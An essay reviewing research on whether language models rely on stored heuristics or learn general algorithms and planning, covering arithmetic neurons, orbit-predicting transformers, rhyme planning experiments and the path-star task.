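In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four openly available language models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300, and the models had to give the answer as the next token. To find which components matter for arithmetic, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two problems' answers.

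When Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, does arithmetic, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. This takes only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a particular digit or to the remainder after division by a small number.

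Three such rules are enough to solve 226 − 68. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers that end in 8, and a third raises those of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (The first neuron is real. The other two are made up, but the researchers found neurons of those types.) The first rule covers 31 answers. Of these, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 also leaves a remainder of 2. All three neurons raise the score of 158, so it ends up highest, although no neuron has done the whole subtraction. The rule about the last digit, for example, needs only the 6 in 226 and the 8 in 68.

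The real model combines many more rules, which overlap. For each of the four operations, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important neurons and matched 91% of them to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if at least 60% of the problems the rule covered were among those the neuron responded to most. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still often answered correctly because the other rules supported the right answer.

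There are 90,601 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300. The model stores far fewer rules than that, but far more than column addition needs. This is evidence against a strong version of the compression argument, since a much shorter program exists and training didn't find it. One reason may be that Llama 3 receives each of these numbers, such as 226, as a single token rather than as separate digits. It would have to learn the digits of every number before it could add in columns. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

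A general algorithm might also appear late in training and replace the rules. To check, the researchers looked at versions of another model, Pythia 6.9B, saved throughout its training. The rules built up gradually, and at every stage removing them made accuracy collapse. But even the finished Pythia model got only 30% of additions right, compared with 97% for Llama 3 8B, so this doesn't show what happens in a model that has nearly mastered addition.

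Column addition isn't a search either, so the arithmetic results can't show whether models search when searching would help.

### Do the same rules work for different wordings?

A model might use separate arithmetic rules for equations, word problems and computer code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested for this in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The format affected performance. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama 3 8B got 97% right when they were written as Python code, 75% as plain equations and 65% as word problems.

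Still, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, these shared neurons alone could perform nearly all of the late layers' computation. When a model solved a problem as code or as a word problem but not as an equation, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. Copying activity from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

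Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared mechanism rather than from separate mechanisms. That may be right, but the neurons whose activity they copied are the ones that produce the answer, so the copying could have transferred an answer that the model had already worked out from the other format. The experiment is better evidence that the formats share a final stage than that they share the earlier stages.

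The neurons' roles also vary more than the paper's abstract suggests. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The figure ranged from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. This is a strict test because a neuron can match several types. On a looser measure, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical types, agreement between two formats averaged 0.75.

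The earlier example assumed that one policy could answer 1,000 addition questions, each worded differently. These results suggest that real models do something similar, although their policy is a collection of rules instead of column addition. New wordings therefore probably add little to *N*.

### Is a collection of rules a general algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), cited by Naganna and colleagues, describe arithmetic in language models as more orderly. They argue that models represent numbers geometrically and use trigonometry to add them. This can work if numbers are positions on a dial, with addition turning the dial forward and subtraction turning it back. To compute 226 − 68, a dial with ten positions starts at 6, and turning it back 8 positions gives 8, the last digit of the answer. A dial with 100 positions starts at 26, and turning it back 68 positions gives 58, the last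 two digits. The same turn works for any starting number, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe two parallel pathways for arithmetic, one for the rough size of the answer and one for precise details. For 226 − 68, a rough estimate of 160 and a last digit of 8 would together give 158. This method works for any pair of numbers as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

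Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a general procedure that comes before calculation. In their account, a model that reads a word problem first represents the operation it needs, so a problem about marbles and one about football scores could both become "add these two numbers."

These accounts are compatible with much of what Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 might detect one position on a ten-position dial, and a neuron for answers from 150 to 180 might belong to the pathway for rough size. The three rules in the subtraction example also suggest a general method, because the last digit and the remainder after division by 3 form a different pair for each number in any run of 30. A model with a neuron for each last digit, each remainder and each range of 30 would be able to solve every such subtraction this way.

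Nikankin and colleagues think that dial-like features are only part of the mechanism, since the models also use many other kinds of rule. The models' mistakes support this view. Llama 3 8B got 84% of multiplications right, whereas an exact algorithm would get them all right. The problems it got wrong had, if anything, more applicable rules than those it got right, but the rules supported the correct answer slightly less strongly. Many approximate rules that usually add up to the right answer would be expected to produce this pattern.

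Training can produce exact algorithms in simpler cases. Nikankin and colleagues cite several studies of small networks that learned a mathematical algorithm for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Those networks learned only one task, so we can't assume that a model trained on varied internet text would do the same. None of the general methods described here involves comparing candidate answers.

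### Planets and the wrong law of gravity

Physics offers another test, because one short law explains a huge variety of orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in new solar systems. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's mechanics or only how to predict the next positions in an orbit.

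They developed a method called the inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. In their simplest case, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The steps "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, train the model a little further on some walks labelled by their end position, and see how it labels other walks. They repeat this with many sets of labels. If the model relies on the walker's position when it learns, it should give the two walks the same label every time, and it should often give different labels to walks that end in different places.

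The probe scores each of these tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer trained on these walks scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, although its top prediction for the next step was always legal. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the weakness is partly specific to transformers.

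For the orbits, the relevant state is the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. After a little further training on simple functions of this state, the transformer often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the force of gravity, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of simulated galaxies, the program instead found a force that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. It found a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. When the predictions came from a model that received the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

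Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned piecemeal heuristics. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If a model's force predictions are simply poor, a program that searches for formulas may fit the errors, which differ from sample to sample. The comparison was also uneven, because the comparison model received the planets' masses directly. The force depends on a planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so a record of positions contains very little information about it.

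In their experiments with the board game Othello, a model trained further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got the board wrong but still got all the legal next moves right. This fits Dalla Riva's point that training rewards only the distinctions that affect predictions. A transformer can also reread the whole list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't need to work out every detail of the board before those details affect which moves are legal.

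### What changed when the training set-up changed?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring bins were as unrelated in the model as two random words. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which bins were close together, and that its internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurry cloud. A model that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

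They therefore trained transformers directly on the coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated when these models continued an orbit, and some planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the models learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. The models then predicted orbits more accurately than those that used bins.

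The models still hadn't learned Newton's approach. A model given the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly but the gravitational force only roughly, as if it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued along it. This approach resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits before Newton explained them. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly but the ellipse only roughly.

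Newton's approach needs only two positions to predict the next one. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, and gravity has a strength of 1 at that distance. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 ago, and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would move by the same amount again, to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it ends up at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Fitting an ellipse takes more positions but averages out noise, and the models with the longer history predicted better.

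The evidence for both methods comes from probes, so the networks may not use the quantities the probes found. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem, with a single planet and the same sun every time. Even so, their results undermine the inference that a model must have learned narrow heuristics if it didn't learn Newton's law. Fitting an ellipse is a general method that works for every orbit in the data. The orbits were equally varied across models, but which general method a model learned depended on its access to earlier positions.

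### How much can word statistics explain?

For ordinary text, the simplest heuristics are word statistics. A 5-gram model, for example, predicts a word from how often it followed the previous four words in the training text. After "the end of the", "day" is a good guess. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how closely language models follow such statistics, using more than 1,400 versions of models saved at many points in training. The models had from 14 million to 12 billion weights.

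They tried to reproduce each model's log probabilities for words in ordinary sentences from three numbers: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Early in training, a weighted sum of these explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. At this stage, the models relied heavily on how common each word is. They later shifted towards longer n-grams, and the weighted sum explained less. But after the first 128 training steps, the three numbers always explained at least half of the variation.

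The 98% figure therefore describes a brief early peak, not mature models. A close match also doesn't show that a model uses n-grams internally. "Day" is likely after "at the end of the", so any good predictor will agree with the statistics there, including one that plans or searches. Michaelov and colleagues left out sentences with capitalized words after the first word, so their test contains hardly any names. A test like this would exclude the murderer's name in the earlier example of a detective novel.

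The match with the three numbers fell furthest in the largest models, which were also starting to do better on standard ability tests. Michaelov and colleagues think these models probably use more complex information as well. The results can't show whether that information comes from longer stored patterns, general procedures or something like search.

### Could a model build search out of heuristics?

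A 2024 forum post, *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, goes furthest, claiming that a bag of heuristics "is all there is" in neural networks. According to the post, each layer applies many simple functions, such as looking up a fact or checking whether two features are both present, and later layers use the results. The post also claims that networks handle new situations by combining these functions in new ways. The author guesses that a thousand to a million such functions might explain one forward pass.

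The post explicitly allows for search and planning, and proposes that networks build them out of heuristics. For example, a chess network could have one rule that scores a knight move, another that scores a bishop move and a third that passes on whichever move scored higher. Together, these simple rules compare two options and choose one by a criterion, which is a very small search. With more rules, a network could also predict the opponent's reply before scoring each move.

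The post uses "heuristic" for any simple building block, not just for narrow rules. In this sense, every computer program is a bag of heuristics, since it is built from simple logical operations. The author admits that the hypothesis can explain almost anything if the bag is large enough. The more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces.

Finding simple rules inside a network therefore doesn't show that it never searches. Researchers would also have to find out how the rules interact, in particular whether some represent alternatives and others choose between them. This is much harder than finding a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180. The post acknowledges that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so the published evidence probably makes networks look simpler than they are.

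### Why hasn't variety produced more general methods?

Even if the evidence is roughly right and pretrained models rely mostly on stored rules, the 2019 argument could still be correct for any of three reasons.

Web text may be less varied than it looks. If documents differ mostly in wording or topic, a small set of rules could cover them, and *N* would be small compared with the amount of training. The arithmetic neurons that work for equations, stories and code fit this explanation.

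The text may instead vary in ways that search doesn't help with. A million biographies contain a million sets of facts, but trying out possible birthplaces doesn't help a model that hasn't stored the right one. The 2019 equation assumes that each bit of run-time optimization is equally useful in every instance. If most of the variety consists of facts to store or sums to calculate, that assumption fails, and even a very large *N* creates little pressure to search.

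Large models may also have enough capacity and training to store whatever rules they need. In support of this, Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more of their training tasks, and Voita and colleagues, cited by Michaelov and colleagues, found that larger models have more neurons that respond only to particular n-grams. But simple word statistics explain less of what the largest models predict, so extra capacity can evidently go into something other than short word patterns. This could include more elaborate heuristics.

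Experiments with models small enough to inspect could help to separate these explanations:

| Change to training | If text contains few distinct tasks | If text has the wrong kind of variety | If models have room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use smaller models on the same text | Little change | Little change | More general methods |
| Add many unrelated tasks that simple rules can solve | More run-time optimization | More stored rules | More stored rules |
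| Add many puzzles that reward trying out options | Search | Search | Stored rules until the puzzles exceed the model's capacity |

The total amount of training should stay the same in each comparison, since more training also makes storage easier. Smaller models are the hardest to interpret, because a model can be too small for a general method as well as for a long list of rules. Michaelov and colleagues found that small models rely more than large ones on how common a word is, which may mean only that they lack the capacity for a better method.

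The transformer's design might also be responsible for these heuristics, whatever the text contains. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the fixed mathematical functions inside small transformers with functions tuned to a particular task. The modified networks learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times as fast as standard ones. On ordinary language, similar changes brought only small improvements. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit language much better than algorithmic tasks. If a modified transformer learned an exact method of addition from the same web text from which Llama 3 learned its collection of rules, a lack of variety in the text would not explain those rules well.

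## Do language models plan ahead when they produce text?

Next-token prediction can train a language model to prepare for later tokens, even though each part of the loss measures only the prediction of a single token. Later positions in a transformer can use the activations computed at earlier ones. If those activations contain information that helps predict later tokens, the total loss on the text falls.

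### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A language model's activity often contains information about words several tokens ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for this. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is useful only for predicting later tokens. For example, a running total doesn't help the model predict the next item on a shop receipt, but it does help predict the number after "Total". The other is breadcrumbs, in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later. After "the violinist", a model may represent music because this helps it predict "played", and the same representation later helps it predict "bow".

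To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used myopic training. In ordinary training, an error on the tenth token also changes how the model processes the first nine. In myopic training, the model can still read its earlier activity, but the error doesn't train it to make that activity more useful for later tokens. A myopic model can follow breadcrumbs but cannot learn to pre-cache, so the difference in loss between it and an ordinary model shows how much pre-caching helps.

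They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, each position supplied a random number, which the model usually had to repeat. Sometimes it instead had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which is much easier if the model has already calculated the function for each number as it arrived. Ordinary models learned to do this, even when there was about a 90% chance that they would never need a given result. Myopic models did little better than a model that always answers zero.

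On real text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 4.6 million short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 per token and the myopic one 3.40. A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so earlier text reduced the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary model and by 1.93 for the myopic one. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provided about 94% of the reduction. Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the ordinary model's predictions of the next token. Another model, which used the ordinary model's past activity but was trained only to predict the next token, had a loss only 0.02 lower.

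Wu and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, from 70 million weights up to 2.8 billion, the largest they tested. This evidence is weaker because the models had ordinary training before the experiment, so the gap depends partly on how much of their earlier pre-caching the myopic training removed.

Pre-caching also covers much more than planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) points out that even an induction head can depend on it. To predict "Okafor" after the second "Ms", a model has to store, at the first "Okafor", the fact that the previous word was "Ms". This information becomes useful only later, but it is a record of earlier text rather than a plan.

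Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the model may compute it at all of them. In a model trained on Othello, they found that the loss on the next move did not contribute to the representation of squares that had no bearing on the next legal moves. Pre-caching and circuit sharing still led the model to represent those squares, though less well.

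In tiny language models trained on simple children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2. The myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, so the higher loss must have come from something else.

Rofin and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, an openly available Google model. Instead, they removed one feature at a time (a feature is a pattern of activity that tends to respond to one concept) and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. A feature that mostly affects later predictions is probably pre-cached. They then trained a simple predictor to guess tokens up to five positions ahead from the model's activity, and it relied less on the pre-cached features than on the others.

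They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But this evidence is about average text, where topic and grammar largely determine what a model can predict about the next few words. Rhyming poetry is different because a word late in the line has to rhyme with a particular word from the line before.

### The rhyme experiment on Claude

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

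To find out how it did this, they used an auxiliary model called a transcoder, which translates a network's activity into features that people can interpret. Features for possible rhyming words, including "rabbit", were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude was much more likely to end the line with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful". When the researchers injected "green", Claude ended the line with it even though it doesn't rhyme.

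Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues object in *What's the Plan?* (2026) that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outsiders cannot inspect. Several groups have since looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### What counts as a plan?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the rhyme experiment to set two conditions for latent planning. An internal representation must cause a word beyond the next token to appear (forward planning) and shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

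Reading a later word from a model's activity doesn't show that either condition is met. For instance, a probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but this counting takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also give an example that could involve forward planning alone. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and without that representation it might not write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" either way, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between.

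Researchers tested openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which leads to "an accountant". The model has to allow for "accountant" before it writes "an". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". The smaller models failed even when they could find the answer. In a similar test with simple subtraction, they got the number right but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

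In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Switching off such features made the models that had succeeded less likely to choose "an". In failed attempts, making these features five times as strong greatly improved the results, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen argue against the objection that the model simply stores "an accountant" as one phrase, because models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", which is a much less plausible phrase to store.

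Couplets need a plan that lasts a whole line, and the models planned much less here. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. It retrieved the rhyming sound from the earlier text only near the end of the line, after features that signal a line's end became active.

Hanna and Ameisen also changed the sound represented at the end of the first line. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the representation influences the last word. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones, except that a few features, mostly in larger models, set up short phrases such as "in the night".

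### Planning in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues found planning to be more widespread. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights by steering them, which means adding a fixed change to a model's activity at one position. To steer from "sick" rhymes to "pain" rhymes, they averaged the model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with each word, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at the end of a new line.

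Given the opening line of a couplet, "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it tended to end the second line with "sun and rain" instead.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring sun and", and had the model finish it. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, at similar rates for steered and unsteered lines. Steering also worked on questions. When a model was steered from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart", it used "an" less often and "a" more often.

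These results seem to contradict those of Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in couplets from some of the same Qwen-3 models. However, the test used by Maar and colleagues is easier to pass. The line that ends "sun and" passes it even if the plan affected only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. The model could then produce the new rhyme whatever the rest of the second line said, so their test might miss a small contribution from those words.

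Both sets of results are consistent with models planning a short phrase at the end of a line. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of steering to two attention heads, components that carry information from one position to another. These heads usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line.

Topic might also explain part of the result. If lines that rhyme with "night" are often about stars and darkness, the model's average activity on them will represent those subjects as well as the sound. Steering with that average could then change the second line's subject and make "light" a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme.

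### Why do decoding, steering and patching disagree?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) investigated where models store information about a rhyme. They trained probes on the activity at the line break to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, these probes did much better than probes on the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

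Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They used patching, which replaces activity from one text with activity from another. If a line ended in "fright", for example, they could insert activity from the same line ending in "fear" and see whether the model now rhymed with "fear". These are their results when they replaced the activity in every layer at one position:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
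|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Five attention heads around layer 30 carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The percentages are rough, since they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very clear.

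Ma and Rui found one model with an active planning site at the line break, while Maar and colleagues found implicit planning in all 23 models they tested. The two studies still agree on most of the facts. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. They also tried steering on the largest model in each family, and the results agreed with those from patching.

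The apparent conflict is mostly about what a change at the last word shows. If patching turns "fright" into "fear", even a model with no plan will rhyme with "fear", provided it looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme. The line break doesn't contain the rhyming word, so an effect from patching there shows that the model has already moved some information forward. That information may be only a sound, though, and the model may not have chosen a word yet. The case for planning in the other models therefore depends mainly on how steering affects the words between the line break and the rhyme.

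The methods also have different weaknesses:

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Train a probe to read information from the activity | The activity contains the information | The model may not use it |
| Steering | Add an average difference, often exaggerated | Activity at that position can change the output | The change may be unlike anything the model produces itself |
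| Patching | Insert activity from another text | The output depends on the activity at that position | Information at another position can hide the effect |

This last weakness may apply to couplets. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information about the rhyme passes directly from the last word of the first line to the second line, which would weaken the effect of any intervention at the line break. Patching could therefore miss a small contribution from the line break in the other models.

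### How far ahead, and along how many routes?

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's activity on a prompt reveals about its activity several tokens later. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Raw activity is too detailed for this calculation, so they first compressed it into a limited set of codes. They ran these tests on small models they had trained on artificial tasks.

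The planning horizon depended on the task. With sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information dropped to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens, but it remained high when the models had to find a route through a network of links. In the shorter route puzzles, the activity on the prompt contained more information about the second stop than about the first. The second stop is next to the goal, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

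They also tested for what they call branch awareness. Each puzzle had two correct routes and one false route, which shared no stops with the correct ones. In puzzles that the model solved by giving one of the correct routes, its activity on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the false one. In longer puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. The model solved 60% of the longer puzzles, compared with 92% of the shorter ones.

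This is some of the best evidence that language models represent alternatives, but it doesn't show that the models compare those alternatives. The researchers say that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning, and they didn't intervene on the representations. A model that marks every stop connected to the goal might produce the same pattern. Both correct routes were also the same length, so neither was better.

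### Is this the kind of planning that the 2019 argument predicts?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches among possibilities. A model that represents "accountant" in time to write "an" is doing latent planning, but it needs to represent only one possibility. "Accountant" could be the word it associates most strongly with financial records.

Claude's couplet comes closer to search because several candidate rhymes were active before the line began. A search might estimate how good the line would be with "rabbit" and with "habit", then choose the better ending. But word associations could produce the same result. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and "carrot" adds support for "rabbit". If researchers suppress "rabbit", "habit" becomes the strongest candidate without the model ever comparing the two lines.

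None of these studies ran the test needed to tell these explanations apart. Researchers would have to find a representation of how good each possible line would be, then lower the value for "rabbit" without changing the representation of the word itself, and see whether the model switches to "habit".

The planning mechanisms also seem to be specialized. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen think models first learn to plan in common tasks where planning reduces the loss most, so their planning abilities develop piecemeal. These abilities are more like heuristics that look a few words ahead than the single routine Wentworth expects varied training to favour, which would work for any goal.

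Still, planning generally increased with model size. If models planned only because they couldn't store enough rules, larger ones should plan less, as Shah suspected might happen with search in chess networks. The largest open model in these studies had 70 billion weights, so larger ones may plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that pretraining may weaken the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant".

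## What does training on recorded text fail to demand?

Recorded text supplies people's decisions, just as it supplies the "an" before "accountant". For example, a model might train on a chat log in which a technician repairs a customer's internet connection. The model predicts each of the technician's questions, but a bad guess only raises the loss, because the next line is always the customer's answer to the question the technician really asked.

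Predicting the log of a repair is different from carrying out the repair, which is a control task. A model doing the repair gets answers only to the questions it asks, so a bad question leaves it with less information. Next-token prediction also scores each token separately. Suppose the repair takes ten decisions with four options each, and any wrong decision ruins it. A model that always gets nine decisions right and guesses the tenth has 90% less loss on these decisions than a model that guesses all ten, but it would complete the repair only 25% of the time.

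Predicting the logs of a thousand kinds of repair may require a model to learn much less than carrying out those repairs would. If the early lines of a log are enough to predict most of the later ones, one simple rule could predict many logs, even when each repair needs a different policy. *N*, the number of distinct policies, would then be much smaller for the predictor than for the technicians.

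### A puzzle with one hard choice

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a puzzle called the path-star task to isolate this effect. Several chains of numbered nodes, called arms, lead away from one start node. The model receives the start node, a goal node at the end of one arm, and a shuffled list of the links between nodes. It then has to output the arm that leads to the goal.

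Suppose that the start is 10, the goal is 18 and the links are:

7→52, 64→25, 10→31, 3→90, 52→18, 10→64, 31→7, 25→3

The correct answer is 10, 31, 7, 52, 18. The model first has to choose between 31 and 64, and the easiest way is to work backwards from the goal: 52 leads to 18, 7 leads to 52, and 31 leads to 7.

With teacher forcing, predicting the later nodes doesn't require any of this. When the model predicts the node after 31, its input already contains 31, and only one link starts there. If the model guesses evenly among 100 possible labels, the four nodes after the start add 4 × log 100, or about 18.4, to the loss. Looking up one link at a time reduces this to log 2, or about 0.7, all of which comes from the choice between 31 and 64.

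Once the model has learned the lookup, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace an arm. It has to learn that from the first node alone, which Bachmann and Nagarajan argue is very hard because several steps have to be right before any of them helps. In the example, getting from 18 back to 31 takes three steps. If the network could use any of ten operations for each step, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a combination with two correct steps would usually predict the first node no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network biased toward repeating the same operation could find the solution much faster.

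They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 puzzles. They then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. With *d* arms, each model did about as well as picking an arm at random, which succeeds with a probability of 1/*d*. These are the results for the GPT-2 model with arms of five nodes, including the start:

| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
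|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Predicting only the first node | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Teacherless training | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Predicting the arm in reverse | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Bachmann and Nagarajan checked that the models relied on the lookup by giving them a randomly chosen first node. With up to ten arms, the GPT-2 model followed that node's arm to its end more than 99% of the time, even when the goal was on another arm. The second row of the table shows that the first node is just as hard to learn when it is the only one to predict, so the lookup doesn't directly stop the model from learning it.

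Teacherless training removes the lookup by replacing the earlier nodes of the answer with a meaningless placeholder, so the model has to predict every node from the puzzle alone. The easiest node to predict is then the one just before the goal. The GPT-2 model learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards to the start. Teacherless training still failed with 20 arms or with arms of 20 nodes, and the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest puzzles. Reversing the answer works much better because the model can find every node by a lookup, but somebody has to know in advance that the problem is easier backwards.

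One lookup rule and a guess account for almost everything that next-token prediction rewards on the 200,000 training puzzles, even though they look extremely varied and nearly all have different answers.

### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the same thing happens with stories. An author may decide that a traitor is secretly loyal before writing the betrayal. Given the betrayal and the traitor's dying confession, a model can easily predict how the plot resolves, so it may never learn that the author planned the betrayal around that ending. They did not test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

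Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, traced part of the difficulty to other features of the puzzle. With 100 labels, even two arms of five nodes allow more than 10¹⁸ puzzles. Almost no graph therefore appears twice in a training set, and a model can fit the set through accidental patterns that fail on new puzzles. Frydenlund reduced this problem by repeating each graph with a different goal.

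Shuffling the links also makes the task harder, because each position in an ordinary language model can read only earlier positions. Connecting 7→52 to 52→18 takes a different procedure depending on which link comes first in the list. Frydenlund proved that such models can represent a solution to the task, but in the 2024 experiments with shuffled links, the models never learned one. A transformer in which every position can read every other did learn the task, succeeding in at least 91% of training runs with two to five arms.

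In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund also got ordinary language models to solve small puzzles with shuffled links, using several changes to training. Hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer worked, as did having the model rank all the later nodes in order instead of predicting only the next one. Asking for routes to nodes partway along an arm also worked, as did mixing puzzles with arms of different lengths, and neither of these two changes required a new objective.

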